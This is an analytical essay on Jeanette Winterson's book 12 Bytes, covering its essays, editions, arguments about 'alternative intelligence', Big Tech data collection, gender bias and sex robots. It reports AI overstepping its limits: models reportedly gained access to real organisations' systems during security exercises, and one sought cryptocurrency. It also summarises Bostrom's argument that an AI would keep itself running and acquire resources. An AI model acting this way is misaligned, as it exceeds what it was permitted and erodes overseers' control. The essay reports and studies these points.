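# Jeanette Winterson's 12 Bytes: its essays on artificial intelligence and how they were received

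## The book, its author and its twelve essays

*12 Bytes* is a collection of twelve linked essays about artificial intelligence (AI) by the British novelist Jeanette Winterson. Jonathan Cape published it in London in July 2021, sixteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. AI means computer systems that do tasks thought to need intelligence, and in 2021 these were mostly systems trained for one kind of task, such as recognising faces or playing Go. Winterson traces the technology back to the Industrial Revolution, interprets it through religion, myth and fiction, and speculates about how it will affect love, sex, gender and death. She mostly welcomes AI and would like to rename it "alternative intelligence". She thinks the danger comes from the people who own and use it.

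Winterson grew up in Accrington, in industrial Lancashire, with adoptive parents who were raising her to be a Pentecostal missionary. According to King's College London (2024), she was writing sermons at six. She left home at 16, and her first novel, *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit* (1985), draws on that childhood. She lost her faith, but Ash (2023), in *Jeanette Winterson wants more life*, still hears the preacher in her fervour and Biblical quotations. Cripps (2022), in *The biggest threat to us all isn't Brexit or Covid*, points out that Winterson wrote about technology in her fiction long before the essays. *The PowerBook* (2000) explores the possibilities of the internet, and the narrator of *The Stone Gods* (2007) falls in love with a robot. *Frankissstein* (2019) reworks Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* with a transgender doctor and a transhumanist in Brexit-era Britain. Transhumanism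 is the view that humans can and should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death.

### How the essays came about

In the introduction, which Penguin's *12 Bytes* (2023) reprints, Winterson dates her interest in artificial intelligence to 2009, when she read *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. He forecasts that machines will become superintelligent and that humans will use them to escape the limits of biology. The "singularity" is the point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast for unaided humans to follow. Winterson read the book twice, "once for the sense and once for the detail". For years afterwards she read *New Scientist* and *Wired* every week, the technology pages of the *New York Times* and the *Atlantic*, and the *Economist* and *Financial Times* to see where the money was going. None of this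 gave her the bigger picture she wanted. She was left with two questions, how did we get here and where might we go, which became the first subtitle of *12 Bytes*.

Winterson does not mention *Frankissstein* in the introduction, but the novel seems to have prepared her for much of the book. Writing it brought her into contact with scientific ideas that she explored further in the essays, according to The Irish Times' *I am not afraid of technology. I am afraid of humans* (2023). Her worry about history also predates the essays. In an interview that The Booker Prizes' *Seven Booker Prize-nominated novels that explore AI* recalls, she said she wrote the novel because people "don't know how we got here".

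The introduction draws on religion as well as technology. In *The Book of J* (1990) the American critic Harold Bloom translated the blessing that Yahweh promises Israel as "More Life into a Time Without Boundaries", and Winterson asks whether computing will offer that. She argues that rich men are fixated on space, but that AI will change time most. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, while computer processors run through billions of cycles, though the comparison is loose because a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once. People may live much longer, perhaps for 1,000 years if the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey is right. The alternative is brain upload, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind to another platform. Ash, who reread *Oranges* alongside the essays, came to see the same idea behind both, since a church that expects people to be converted must already believe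 that a self can be remade.

Winterson says her "modest" aim is to reach readers "who imagine they are not much interested in AI", biotech or Big Tech. Big Tech means the few very large companies, such as Google, Amazon and Facebook (now Meta), that hold most users' data. She says she did not set out to write a history of AI. The title plays on computing terms by calling the twelve essays bytes, a byte being eight bits and a bit a single 0 or 1.

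Winterson does sketch some history, though, and introduces most of the terms she relies on. John McCarthy, an American computer scientist, coined "artificial intelligence" in the mid-1950s. He and his friend Marvin Minsky expected computers to reach human levels by the 1970s, while the British mathematician Alan Turing thought 2000 more realistic. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov at chess until 1997. Winterson blames the delay on a lack of computing power. A machine passes the Turing test, which Turing proposed in 1950, if a person in conversation with it cannot tell it from a human. Winterson wrote in 2021 that "we aren't there yet."

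Winterson thinks AI will surely be followed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can understand and learn across all kinds of task at least as well as a person. She uses the term loosely, writing of AGI "or superintelligence" as if the two were the same, though many writers reserve the second word for machines well beyond human ability. Australian Book Review defines her AGI differently, as the stage at which AI programs and replicates itself. The most distant future she considers is post-human, with the leading form of intelligent life no longer *Homo sapiens* as we know it.

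### The four zones

Winterson sorts the essays into four "zones" of three. The Dutch publisher's extract, *Twaalf bytes*, has the complete contents page and keeps several of the English titles. Fantasy Literature's review, *12 Bytes*, is the fullest essay-by-essay account in English and goes through the collection more or less in order.

Zone One, "The Past", opens with "Love(lace) Actually", an essay about two young women, Mary Shelley (born 1797) and Ada Lovelace (born 1815), who in Winterson's telling both saw AI coming. Shelley began *Frankenstein* at eighteen, on a wet holiday by Lake Geneva in 1816, after Lord Byron proposed that everyone in the party write a supernatural story. In the novel, a scientist builds a creature from body parts and electricity. For Winterson, the book is a message in a bottle that the present generation is the first able to open, because it too has begun to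 create new forms of life, using zeros and ones instead of corpses. Some of this new intelligence is embodied in a physical form, such as a robot, and some is non-embodied and exists only as software. Winterson returns to this distinction throughout *12 Bytes*.

Lovelace was the daughter Byron left behind in England. He gave instructions that poetry should not lead her astray, and her mother, a gifted amateur mathematician, gladly hired mathematics tutors as an antidote. One of them, Augustus De Morgan, feared that the subject would strain her health, but he rated her above any boy he had taught. At seventeen she went to a party at the London house of Charles Babbage, who had persuaded the British government to give him £17,000 for his Difference Engine, a hand-cranked machine to calculate and print mathematical tables. A working part of it stood in his drawing room. Lovelace was fascinated,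 Babbage lent her the plans, and the two began a long correspondence.

Babbage's next design, the Analytical Engine, was to take its instructions from punched cards, an idea he borrowed from Jacquard's mechanical looms. He never built it. Lovelace saw that such a machine could work out a result that no human had worked out beforehand, and for this Winterson calls her the world's first computer programmer, for a computer that did not exist. The political theorist John Keane (2025), in *A Dozen More Bytes*, is more cautious and writes only that she is "said to have written" the first program. Winterson also credits Lovelace with inspiring the Turing test, which is generous. Turing's 1950 paper answered her remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. The rest of the essay discusses the women who worked on ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, and whether machines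 can be creative.

"A Loom With a View" starts with the punched-card looms and gives a short history of automation. It also looks ahead. In a passage quoted on a reader's web page, *12 BYTES*, Winterson predicts that within 25 years many separate inventions will work together, including driverless cars, smart implants, voice assistants and the Internet of Things (everyday objects, from fridges to clothing, that connect to the internet and exchange data). She expects the result to be "co-operating systems" rather than mere tools.

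Sources disagree about the title of the third essay. Fantasy Literature gives it as "From Sci-Fi to Wi-Fi to Mi-Fi", but on the contents page of the Dutch translation, *Twaalf bytes*, it ends with "My-Wi", which a translator would have had no reason to invent. The essay is the longest of the twelve, at nearly forty pages in Dutch. The Kirkus reviewer says Winterson moves from vacuum tubes and transistors to the internet, Wi-Fi, privacy and smartphones, subjects that fit this title better than any other in the book. "My-Wi" is presumably the step after the smartphone. Winterson told Cripps that brain implants may soon connect people directly to the Internet of Things: "We won't need a device; we will be the device."

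Zone Two, "What's Your Superpower?", covers religion and physics. In "Gnostic Know-How", Winterson compares enthusiasm for AI with Gnosticism, a family of religious movements from the first centuries AD whose followers believed that the material world is a prison and that secret knowledge frees the spirit from it. *12 Bytes / Essays on Big Tech & AI* (2022), a blog post by a reader who heard her speak in Singapore, reproduces the central passage. In Winterson's comparison, the believers are transhumanists, life-extension enthusiasts and people who hope to upload their brains, while the sceptics hold the orthodox position that being human is special. The technologists, mostly men, are a priesthood above both groups and think of themselves as chosen. Winterson adds that people from religious homes watch all this "fascinated and horrified in equal measure".

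"He Ain't Heavy, He's My Buddha" runs from Greek philosophy through Newton to Einstein. Winterson pairs quantum physics with Buddhism and contrasts both with the picture of the universe as a mechanism. "Coal-Fired Vampire" is about the wish not to die, from Gilgamesh and Dracula to frozen bodies and uploaded minds. Winterson warns that a person could live for ever and still have the mind of a medieval count.

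Zone Three, "Sex and Other Stories", covers life in close contact with machines. In "Hot for a Bot", Winterson goes from the automata of earlier centuries to AI sex dolls. "Men do seem to think that a woman can be manmade," she writes. The next essay, whose Dutch title means "My Bear Can Talk", is about robots and software as companions and carers. "Fuck the Binary" is about gender and whether dealing with minds that have neither sex nor race could loosen human ideas of both.

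The last zone is "The Future". Its first essay, whose Dutch title means "The Future Is Not Female", examines why so few women work in computing, which women the histories have left out, and what has raised the numbers. "Jurassic Car Park" and the closing essay discuss the fear of machines that turn on their makers, as in the *Terminator* films, and the ways people might misuse AI. The closing essay's Dutch title, "Ik heb lief, dus ik ben", means "I love, therefore I am", a play on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". In it, Winterson argues that people have treated love as a weakness and a distraction from reason throughout history, and that this is both the problem and the solution.

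### The manner of the essays

The essays are short, about 5,000 words each by Cripps's estimate, and Winterson writes them as if she were talking. She likes numerals, one-line paragraphs and sudden changes of subject. "I would like to start in 2 places simultaneously," she writes, in a line quoted by Sydney Review of Books. After she notes in the introduction that humans die, the next paragraph reads, in full, "And we hate it." Keane describes choppy sentences, throwaway lines, proverbs and swearing, all used to teach. The subjects Winterson explains include Boolean algebra (the logic of true and false on which computer circuits run) and qubits, the units of quantum computing.

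She also repeats herself, and warns the reader about it. The essays "are pieces of a jigsaw, but they also stand alone", so Lovelace and Turing appear in the first essay and again in the fourth. Her main claims about AI are also seldom confined to one place. She returns to them in later essays, alongside subjects such as vampires and Buddhism.

### Editions and the added chapter

Cripps gives the publication date of Winterson's *12 Bytes* (2021) as 29 July 2021, but the e-book is dated 22 July. The subtitle at the time was *How We Got Here, Where We Might Go Next*, and the reviewer for the New Statesman (2021) was relieved that it "at least" included a "might". Grove Press published the American hardcover on 12 October 2021, and the credit line of an extract from it, Winterson's *More Life Into a Time Without Boundaries*, has the same subtitle.

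The later subtitle, *How Artificial Intelligence Will Change the Way We Live and Love*, drops the earlier "might". It was in use before the paperback appeared, since a notice for a March 2022 event, the University of Cambridge's *Professor Sarah Dillon in conversation with Jeanette Winterson* (2022), gives it as the subtitle of the Jonathan Cape edition. The Vintage paperback of Winterson's *12 Bytes* (2022) came out on 13 October 2022, and the publisher advertised it as "Now with a new chapter". Grove's paperback of February 2023 has 368 pages, compared with 336 in the hardcover of the same dimensions, which would leave room for an extra chapter.

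Neither publisher says in its description what the new chapter is about, but the metaverse is a reasonable guess. Winterson (2023), in *The Future of Ghosts*, describes it as "a virtual world with digital twins in our world", and Keane quotes her, from *12 Bytes*, calling it "the next step on our evolutionary journey". In October 2021, three months after the first edition came out, Facebook renamed itself Meta and made the metaverse its mission (New Statesman, *Living in an immaterial world*, 2022). The timing suggests that Keane is quoting the added chapter, but the word had been in circulation since Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), and Winterson could easily have used it earlier. Keane cites the book under its later subtitle but gives no page or edition for the quotations, so it remains unclear whether they come from the new chapter. If they do, Keane's complaint that Winterson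 indulges a fantasy of life without bodies rests partly on pages that the reviewers of 2021 never saw.

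## Alternative intelligence: why Winterson welcomes minds without bodies

Winterson ends her introduction, which Penguin reprints, by asking readers to drop the name "artificial intelligence": "Perhaps alternative intelligence is more accurate. And we need alternatives." The new name describes the machine as a different kind of mind rather than a fake version of the human one. By "alternatives" she means a way out of war and climate breakdown, both of which she blames on people's habit of separating themselves from one another and from the rest of nature.

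A reader could accept the first meaning and reject the second, because a mind could be very unlike ours and still fail to help with the climate, or make things worse. Winterson needs a reason to expect a different mind to behave better, and she looks for it mainly in religion. Her use of the phrase has also shifted. TEDxTallinn's notice for her TED talk describes alternative intelligence as what forms when human and machine intelligence merge, so that people become part of it.

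Keane finds the new name unconvincing because Winterson never says what intelligence is. He draws on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several intelligences, including ones for words, numbers, music and movement, and on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that emotions can be intelligent. Keane's example is a group of women working out why they are angry at how men treat them at work. Their reasoning draws on self-respect and a sense that their well-being is at risk, and it is unclear what a machine's alternative would be. The objection helps Winterson a little, because if human intelligence isn't a single thing, there is less reason to call a machine's version counterfeit. But it also leaves "smarter than us", an idea she relies on, without a fixed meaning. Keane prefers the computational linguist Emily Bender's proposal to replace "AI" with "automation".

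Winterson does not set out her case for these minds in one place. A reader can assemble it from the introduction, the essays on religion and the interviews she gave, and it goes roughly like this:

1. AI will soon stop being a tool and become a form of life, with AGI to follow.
2. A mind does not need a body, and the human attachment to bodies is a recent habit.
3. A mind without a body has no use for land, goods or status, so it will look for connection, as Buddhism teaches people to do.
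4. Humans should therefore welcome such minds, and may end up merging with them.

### From tool to life-form

Cripps quotes Winterson's prediction that AI "will not be a tool for long" and will become a life-form that "outsmarts us". AGI systems would set their own goals and make their own decisions. Thomas-Corr (2021), in *Jeanette Winterson’s vision of the future of AI is messianic*, cites her example of a machine that can make cheese on toast while chatting about the garden.

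Her support for this is mostly historical. Everything people do "is a fiction until it's a fact", she writes, and she lists flight, space travel and instant conversation over long distances. Nacer (2026), in *Jeanette Winterson, conteuse de nos futurs avec l’intelligence artificielle*, still gives that passage a prominent place five years later. The precedents are real, but Winterson picked only dreams that came true. People also dreamed for centuries of machines that would run for ever without fuel. Her list shows that a far-fetched idea may come true, which is not enough to support her case.

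The prediction also conflates separate claims. AGI refers to what a system can do, and a system could do everything a person can without being alive or feeling anything. Winterson seems to have grown more careful about this. In Penguin's *The human experience and AI with Jeanette Winterson*, a podcast recorded after she published the ghost stories of *Night Side of the River* (2023), she says that all AI is at present a tool and treats sentience as an open question. If it comes, she says, "I don't know what we do." She is surer that people will get attached to AI whether or not it is sentient, since anyone who has had a teddy bear knows that people can get attached to things that aren't alive. She doubts that it matters whether an AI cares about its user, because people are so often wrong about which humans care about them.

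Winterson's remark in 2021 that machines could not yet pass the Turing test no longer holds. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time and then say which was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Keane's statement in October 2025 that AI engineers had so far failed the test was already out of date.

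The result gives Winterson only limited support, though, because Turing's test uses humans as the benchmark, and a machine passes when its differences from them don't show. If AI matters because it is another kind of mind, then imitating a person well is weak evidence that it is one. Keane makes a related complaint that, in the wider debate, both optimists and pessimists assume human superiority and seldom define "human".

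### Minds without bodies

Winterson thinks that what she calls "human-centred body anxiety" is both recent and wrong. Thomas-Corr reports her argument that people have always had myths about shape-shifters, and that in many parts of the world they still believe they live among spirits, angels and gods. Winterson answers the complaint that nobody can have a real relationship with something that lacks a body by saying that much of what matters in human life "isn't embodied at all". Allington quotes that line in *Freewheeling Futures* and notices that Winterson feels the need to add "I mean this seriously" at one point in her case for separating mind from body.

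Winterson sees robots as only a stage in humans' move towards "pure AGI". She calls them "transitional objects", in a phrase that Keane quotes. This is the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott's term for the blanket or soft toy that helps a small child manage apart from its mother. Winterson expects people to need a physical object at first and later to do without it.

Belief in angels shows that people find it easy to imagine minds without bodies and to feel close to them, which helps Winterson's argument about relationships. But it is not evidence that a mind can exist without a body, since believers in angels may be mistaken.

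Software runs on physical chips, housed in buildings. Keane mentions the enormous quantities of water and electricity that data centres consume. Allington reads *12 Bytes* alongside Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021), which describes an artificial lake of toxic black mud in Inner Mongolia, the runoff from a mine holding nearly 70% of the world's rare earth reserves. Winterson calls an AI non-embodied, and she is right that it has no fixed body and can move between machines. But it still needs land, metal and power, which creates a problem for the next step in her argument.

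Keane raises a different difficulty, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in the 1980s that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Keane concludes that human common sense rests on tacit knowledge that programmers cannot turn into code. This is now a weak argument for a limit on AI in general, because current systems learn from examples and nobody has to write the knowledge down. Moravec's observation may even favour Winterson. If computers first acquired the skills that depend least on a body, a mind without a body looks more plausible, although its abilities might be rather uneven.

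### Gnostics, Buddhists and "ole-time religion"

Winterson draws on two religious traditions to describe what such minds would want. She writes that the Gnostics thought being "made of meat" was ridiculous and hoped to leave the body for "non-embodied light". From Buddhism she takes the idea of living without grasping at things. She predicts that AGI will have no interest in "thingness" and will look for "relatedness, for connection, for what can be called the dance". She hopes it will help humans to end suffering. The Spectator Australia's reviewer summarizes her position as being that current dreams of AI are "the wrong religions" and that any AI will probably be a Buddhist. The reviewer also quotes some playful evidence, that a program is reincarnated every time it updates.

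These traditions are less compatible than Winterson suggests. The Gnostic escape from matter requires a self that escapes, but most Buddhist schools deny that a permanent self exists. They also teach that suffering comes from craving, including the craving to go on existing. By that standard, the wish to upload one's brain and live for ever is an example of the craving that Buddhism tries to end.

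Winterson also compares AI enthusiasm, much less flatteringly, with the Pentecostalism of her childhood. She finds a creed and heretics in the way people talk about AI, and says that "we are creating a God-figure", cleverer than humans and free of their frailties. Some believers expect the end times, while others expect a saviour who will release them from labour, misery, death, monogamy, childbearing and doubt. Allington notes that she invites readers to add their own wishes to the list. She plainly enjoys mocking these hopes, but a machine that helps to end suffering would fit among them.

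### A mind without greed

The Buddhist machine matters more to Winterson's case than its playful presentation suggests, because it connects a different kind of mind with a better future. Allington is open to the idea but doubts that Buddhist enlightenment will be compatible with an AI that thinks and makes decisions for itself. He doesn't develop this doubt, but one possible reason for it is that Buddhists achieve non-attachment through long practice against cravings they already have, and this practice includes training in compassion. A system that never had cravings is free of greed only as a thermostat is, without having achieved anything, so we can't infer from its lack of greed whether it would care for anyone.

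The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made a more damaging argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that a high level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be wise or kind. He then argues that most final goals give an agent the same intermediate ones. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems, cure a disease or make paperclips will do better with more computing power, energy and raw material, and will fail if somebody switches it off too early. It therefore has a reason to acquire resources and keep running, whether or not it takes pleasure in owning things.

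Bostrom rejects an idea close to Winterson's premise, that because people pile up wealth largely for comfort and status, a machine with no social rivals would be content with little. He argues that advanced technology could turn almost any matter or energy into a means to almost any end. An AI could therefore have reasons to acquire more, though his argument does not prove that every AI would act on them. A machine might have a modest goal, or care enough about people to leave their things alone. But its good behaviour would then come from its goals, whereas Winterson tries to derive it from the lack of a body.

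There is now some evidence that AI can cause harm without being greedy. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises that the instructions described as simulations. The company found that the models had pursued the set task recklessly, but found no sign of goals beyond it. One model went looking for cryptocurrency because it needed a phone number to register an email address, a small example of Bostrom's point.

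Winterson sees part of the problem herself. She allows in *12 Bytes* that a superior intelligence might keep people as pets or fence them off like the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park*. She goes further in *The Future of Us*, an essay for the Manchester arts organisation Factory International, where she writes that most of the planet's problems "could be solved by removing humans" and that readers should not blame the machines if they do so. This objection to her idea of AI as an alternative to climate breakdown is harder to answer than any her critics raise, because a machine with no attachment to things and a serious wish to save the planet may have no attachment to people either. She also writes in the essay that bias lies in the data and in the goals people set for machines, which brings her fairly close to Bostrom.

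### Merging, implants and upload

Winterson answers the fear of a rival species by saying that humans can join it. Once they "become part of the toolkit", she writes, there will be "no 'us' and 'it'". She expects the Internet of Things to start the "gradual dissolution" of *Homo sapiens* in the 2020s. According to Thomas-Corr, she can hardly wait, given how violent, greedy and "generally vile" people are. But in the longer passage that Allington quotes, Winterson doubts the value of enhancement. She asks what would be the point of opening the garage with a finger, or running faster than a cheetah, if people were still all of those things. The doubt is a good one, because merging would give new powers to the same people. Her solution is for cooperation to replace competition, which an implant cannot bring about.

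It is also unclear how much choice Winterson thinks people have. Cripps reports that she sees the move towards a transhuman future as inevitable, while Nacer thinks she believes humanity can still choose its future, despite the influence of the technology companies. Her appeals to readers make more sense on Nacer's reading, since urging people to welcome something they cannot refuse would have little point.

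In 2021 Winterson thought that the kind of brain implants she had described to Cripps, then in trials, were likely to let people switch things on by thought "within the next decade". That forecast runs to 2031, and part of it has happened. In September 2024 the American company Synchron announced that a man with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, had used its brain implant to control Amazon's Alexa, and through it devices in his home. But he was a volunteer in a medical trial, and the implant restored some of the control he had lost to illness. Winterson was describing healthy people having an operation so that they can stop carrying a phone. She also worried that people would accept each small step and find out too late that they were in "a Big Brother situation".

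Winterson told Cripps she "would love" to have her own brain uploaded, though she thinks she is too old to benefit. She wants to change shape as well as live longer, and in the podcast for Penguin she imagines coming back down from the cloud as an eagle, a greyhound or a seal. She has no interest in having her body frozen, which she calls "the cassette tape of death technology", because nobody will need their old body if minds can be separate from bodies.

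Winterson describes brain upload as a transfer, but computers usually move information by copying it. If a machine made a perfect copy of her mind while she was alive, the copy might believe it was Jeanette Winterson, but she would still die. Her wish to download into more than one shape makes the puzzle worse, since there could then be several of her. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He concluded that identity is not what matters, and that having a copy with the right psychological links to oneself is about as good as ordinary survival. He thought the Buddha would have agreed. Winterson could accept Parfit's view, but she would have to give up the Gnostic picture of a self that survives intact when it leaves the body.

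Keane's main objection is more practical. More than eight billion people live on a degraded planet, a third of them have never been online, and their bodies "are going nowhere". He quotes Samuel Beckett's *Endgame*: "you're on Earth, there's no cure for that!" Keane wants people to learn to live on the planet they have, and he grants that some AI tools may help, such as those that monitor the breeding of endangered species. He complains that *12 Bytes* mentions the climate and low-carbon solutions only in passing. If he is right, this is awkward for Winterson, because climate breakdown is one of the two things AI was supposed to be an alternative to.

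Keane also traces the post-human future to Christian belief, calling it a worldly version of the Rapture, when, many evangelicals believe, Jesus will return and take the saved into eternal life. The comparison has some merit, though a forecast can resemble a religious belief and still be true, and Winterson noticed the likeness between AI enthusiasm and religion well before Keane did. It is most useful for showing what she leaves out about upload. Believers in the Rapture don't have to explain how it works, because God does it. Winterson doesn't rely on God, but she doesn't explain how upload would work either. The two visions also differ because a Pentecostal's identity, as Ash pointed out in the New Statesman, stops being fluid at conversion, while Winterson wants to be able to convert repeatedly.

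### A machine writes about grief

In 2021 Winterson was not worried about novels written by AI. She told Cripps that she did not expect them to be very good, but that "lots of novels aren't very good anyway". *12 Bytes* includes the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy's bolder forecast that Alexa will win the Nobel Prize for Literature in 2050.

Winterson praised in the *Guardian* a short story that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted in March 2025. An unreleased model wrote it after Altman asked for metafiction (fiction that draws attention to its own making) about AI and grief. The narrator is an AI that a woman called Mila uses to hear again from Kai, whom she has lost, and it keeps reminding the reader that it has no kitchen, no sense of smell and no feelings. Ingram, in *Can OpenAI do creative writing?*, quotes Winterson as saying that machines cannot feel but can be "taught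 what feeling feels like", and that the beauty of the story lies in its "understanding of its lack of understanding". Ingram liked the story too, and asks whether it matters who or what wrote a text that moves us.

Winterson was applying the argument of *12 Bytes* to a piece of fiction, and she valued the story for the ways its narrator is not human. Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM* objects that she "loves the idea of loving an AI story". Its author, a novelist, finds only one half-hearted paragraph about the story's contents in her article, and thinks nobody would have noticed the story if it had come out under a human name in a literary magazine. In the one passage Winterson quotes, the narrator curls its "non-fingers" around the idea of mourning, because its training data connects mourning with oceans, silence and the colour blue. The novelist objects that mourning, oceans and blue appear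 nowhere else in the story.

The narrator also calls itself "a democracy of ghosts", a phrase from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin* (1957) that bears more directly on the word "alternative". It says it comforted Mila with a certain line because "a hundred thousand voices agreed" on it. In the *Guardian* article, as Counter Craft quotes it, Winterson says that AI's "capacity to be 'other' is just what the human race needs". But the voices in this story were human, and the model had learned from them how to talk about grief.

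## People as the danger: power, data, gender and love

The second main argument of *12 Bytes* is that the danger in AI comes from people. An AI that learns about grief from people can also learn their prejudices. In 2023, Winterson told The Irish Times, "I am not afraid of technology: I am afraid of humans." Readers can agree without believing that AI will ever be alive, because they only need to accept that people misuse powerful tools. She had said much the same about *Frankissstein* in an interview with CCCB Lab, complaining that every human invention "ends up being used in the worst possible way".

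"Humans" is a broad category, and Winterson also told the Irish Times that she was troubled by who controls AI, a "small, secretive group" that releases only the information it wants to. This narrower fear calls for a different response, because a government can regulate a few companies, but it's hard to see what it could do about human nature. Winterson moves between the two fears, and most of her historical evidence fits the narrower one better.

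### Who gained from the looms

Winterson's history starts with enclosure. From the eighteenth century, Parliament passed thousands of acts that turned common land, where villagers had grazed animals and gathered fuel, into private farmland. People who lost the use of the commons came to depend on wages, and the new factories paid women less than men. In UNSW Sydney's *The Art & Science of AI*, she tells the AI researcher Toby Walsh that in this period, when somebody invented a machine that did the work of eight men, the owner sacked seven and halved the wages of the eighth. She describes Manchester families living ten to a basement without running water, when the average lifespan in the city was 30.

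Winterson sees the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in protest between 1811 and 1816, as opponents of exploitation, although their name is now an insult for anyone who dislikes technology. The novelist and campaigner Doctorow (2022), in *Science Fiction is a Luddite Literature*, explains the economics behind this reading. The machines produced more cloth in fewer hours, so the owners could have shortened the working day. Instead, they employed fewer people for the same long hours at lower rates and kept the savings. Doctorow writes that a Martian watching through a telescope could not tell why the gains should go to the owners and not the workers.

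In 1812 the government responded with a bill to make frame-breaking punishable by death. Lord Byron attacked it in the House of Lords. Winterson told Walsh that Byron was the only person in Parliament to vote against it, but Samuel Romilly and several other MPs opposed it in the Commons.

The parallel supports Winterson well on who benefits, but less well on whether the technology itself is harmless. Walsh points out that the Industrial Revolution took about fifty years, whereas a company can now release a language model to a billion customers overnight. Winterson agrees that the speed may be too much for people. But that speed comes partly from the technology itself, and even well-meaning owners could introduce it faster than workers can retrain.

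### "We share. Big Tech collects"

Winterson thinks Big Tech repeats the pattern with data. "This isn't wealth creation; it is wealth extraction," she writes of Amazon, Google and Facebook, in a line Allington quotes. Mill owners at least paid for labour, but social networks get their raw material, data, from users for free. Koning, a computer scientist who reviewed the book for a journal of science and Christian faith in 2022, highlights her mockery of the phrase "sharing economy". "Did you imagine you owned your face?" Winterson asks, and she writes, "We share. Big Tech collects."

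According to Keane, Winterson claims that Meta spends 1% of its revenue on wages, but this figure looks wrong. In 2020 Facebook had about 58,600 employees and reported median pay of about $263,000, which suggests a wage bill nearer 18% of revenue. The 1% may come from *Radical Markets* (2018) by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who compared wages with the company's total value. The argument about unpaid users doesn't depend on how much Facebook pays its programmers.

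Winterson finds it especially galling that people cooperate with surveillance. In *The internet of things*, her review for Australian Book Review, Stubbings quotes Winterson's remark that people have accepted "levels of surveillance dictators could only dream about", and have done so "freely, willingly, actually without noticing". That description is contradictory, because people can't willingly accept something they haven't noticed. Users share the blame if they knew the terms and agreed anyway, but the companies are mostly at fault if they hid the terms in documents that nobody reads.

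She expects the home to be next. Cripps describes the "fully smart houses" of *12 Bytes*, where the fridge locks itself if the owner eats too much and the system monitors everyone's health. Each convenience produces data that others can analyse and act on, and Winterson thinks this will change the idea of a private self. When she spoke to Cripps, journalists had just revealed that governments were using the Israeli spyware Pegasus to turn politicians' and reporters' phones into listening devices. She called this "the new normal", although it differs from the smart home because no one agrees to Pegasus in return for a convenience.

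The companies and governments that collect the data also use it to change what people buy and how they vote. Stubbings cites China's social credit scores, the 2016 American election and the Brexit referendum as confirmation. The Brexit example is shaky, because the British data regulator reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica, the firm most often accused, had only made early enquiries about work connected with the referendum.

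### Missing women and male data

In the introduction, Winterson asks why so few women seem interested in computing and whether this was always so. It wasn't, and she names some of the women popular histories leave out. Grace Hopper wrote an early compiler, a program that translates instructions into code a machine can run. Katherine Johnson, a NASA mathematician, checked the computer's figures by hand before John Glenn orbited the Earth in 1962. That same year Stephanie Shirley, who had come to Britain as a child refugee from Nazi Germany, founded a British software company and staffed it mostly with women. She went by "Steve" in business. Hicks's *Interview with Dame Stephanie Shirley* describes the company's work for British industry and government, which included programming Concorde's black box flight recorder.

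Winterson blames women's disappearance from computing partly on a myth about talent. "Men invented the geek-gene," she writes, "and then worshipped it as God-given." Good evidence supports her. Carnegie Mellon University, in Pittsburgh, raised women's share of its new computer science students from 7% in 1995 to 42% in 2000, partly by no longer favouring applicants who already knew how to program. That rise was too fast for genetic change to explain. Fantasy Literature credits her essay on the subject with not just complaining but proposing remedies that have already produced results.

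According to Keane, Winterson says that 80% of engineers in the AI industry are men. The gap has narrowed a little. The World Economic Forum and LinkedIn found in 2025 that women made up about 29% of LinkedIn members listing AI engineering skills, up from about 24% in 2018.

For Winterson, this affects more than fairness at work. Stubbings explains that Winterson treats data sets as stories, most of them written by men and largely about men. An AI system that learns from them will pass on their assumptions. *Heteronormative Technology* (Martori, 2022) quotes the standard example from *Frankissstein*. Amazon built a program to rank job applicants and trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers corrected for particular words, but they couldn't be sure the program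 wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and the company abandoned it.

The case supports Winterson's claim that the bias came from people, though nobody at Amazon had to intend it. It also makes it hard to defend her scattered descriptions of AI tools as "neutral", which Keane criticises. A character in *Frankissstein* says that "there is nothing neutral about AI". In her later essay for Factory International, Winterson writes that a machine has no "inherent bias". The two statements are compatible if she means that a machine is unbiased until people train it, but the machines people use have already been trained.

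### Harmony and the talking bear

Her hardest case is the AI sex doll. Matt McMullen's Californian company developed Harmony, which has a silicone body, an animatronic talking head and a programmable personality. The buyer can choose from 42 nipple colours and 14 styles of labia, and the vagina detaches for cleaning. *Are Women About to Be Replaced?*, in the conservative magazine Salvo, adds that dolls of this kind remember past conversations and that owners can make them shy, jealous or chatty. McMullen, who used to produce Halloween masks, says he is helping "people who are extremely lonely".

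According to Devanny's *Radical and Regressive* (2026), Winterson accepts that sex robots could make the sex industry safer, loosen the constraints of monogamy and save otherwise happy relationships that lack sex, but she still condemns them. One reason is that manufacturers market them as alternatives to women, an awkward word for a writer who wants AI to stand for "alternative intelligence". Another is that a robot cannot refuse, so the man is always sure of the outcome, "because it will be the outcome he wants". Winterson calls that dangerous. Some makers offer a "frigid" setting, which lets the owner simulate rape.

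She also argues that the dolls will affect real women, because she finds it incredible that getting used to a partner who never ages, objects or leaves will have no effect on how men treat anyone else. That is plausible, but it needs evidence. Nazlıpınar Subaşı (2023), in *A New Era of Fetishism*, shares Winterson's hostility to sexbots but describes the research on their benefits and risks as limited and speculative. Winterson's objection to what the dolls represent does not depend on that research. She says they look like the male fantasy of a woman and behave in a way that contradicts everything feminism has fought for.

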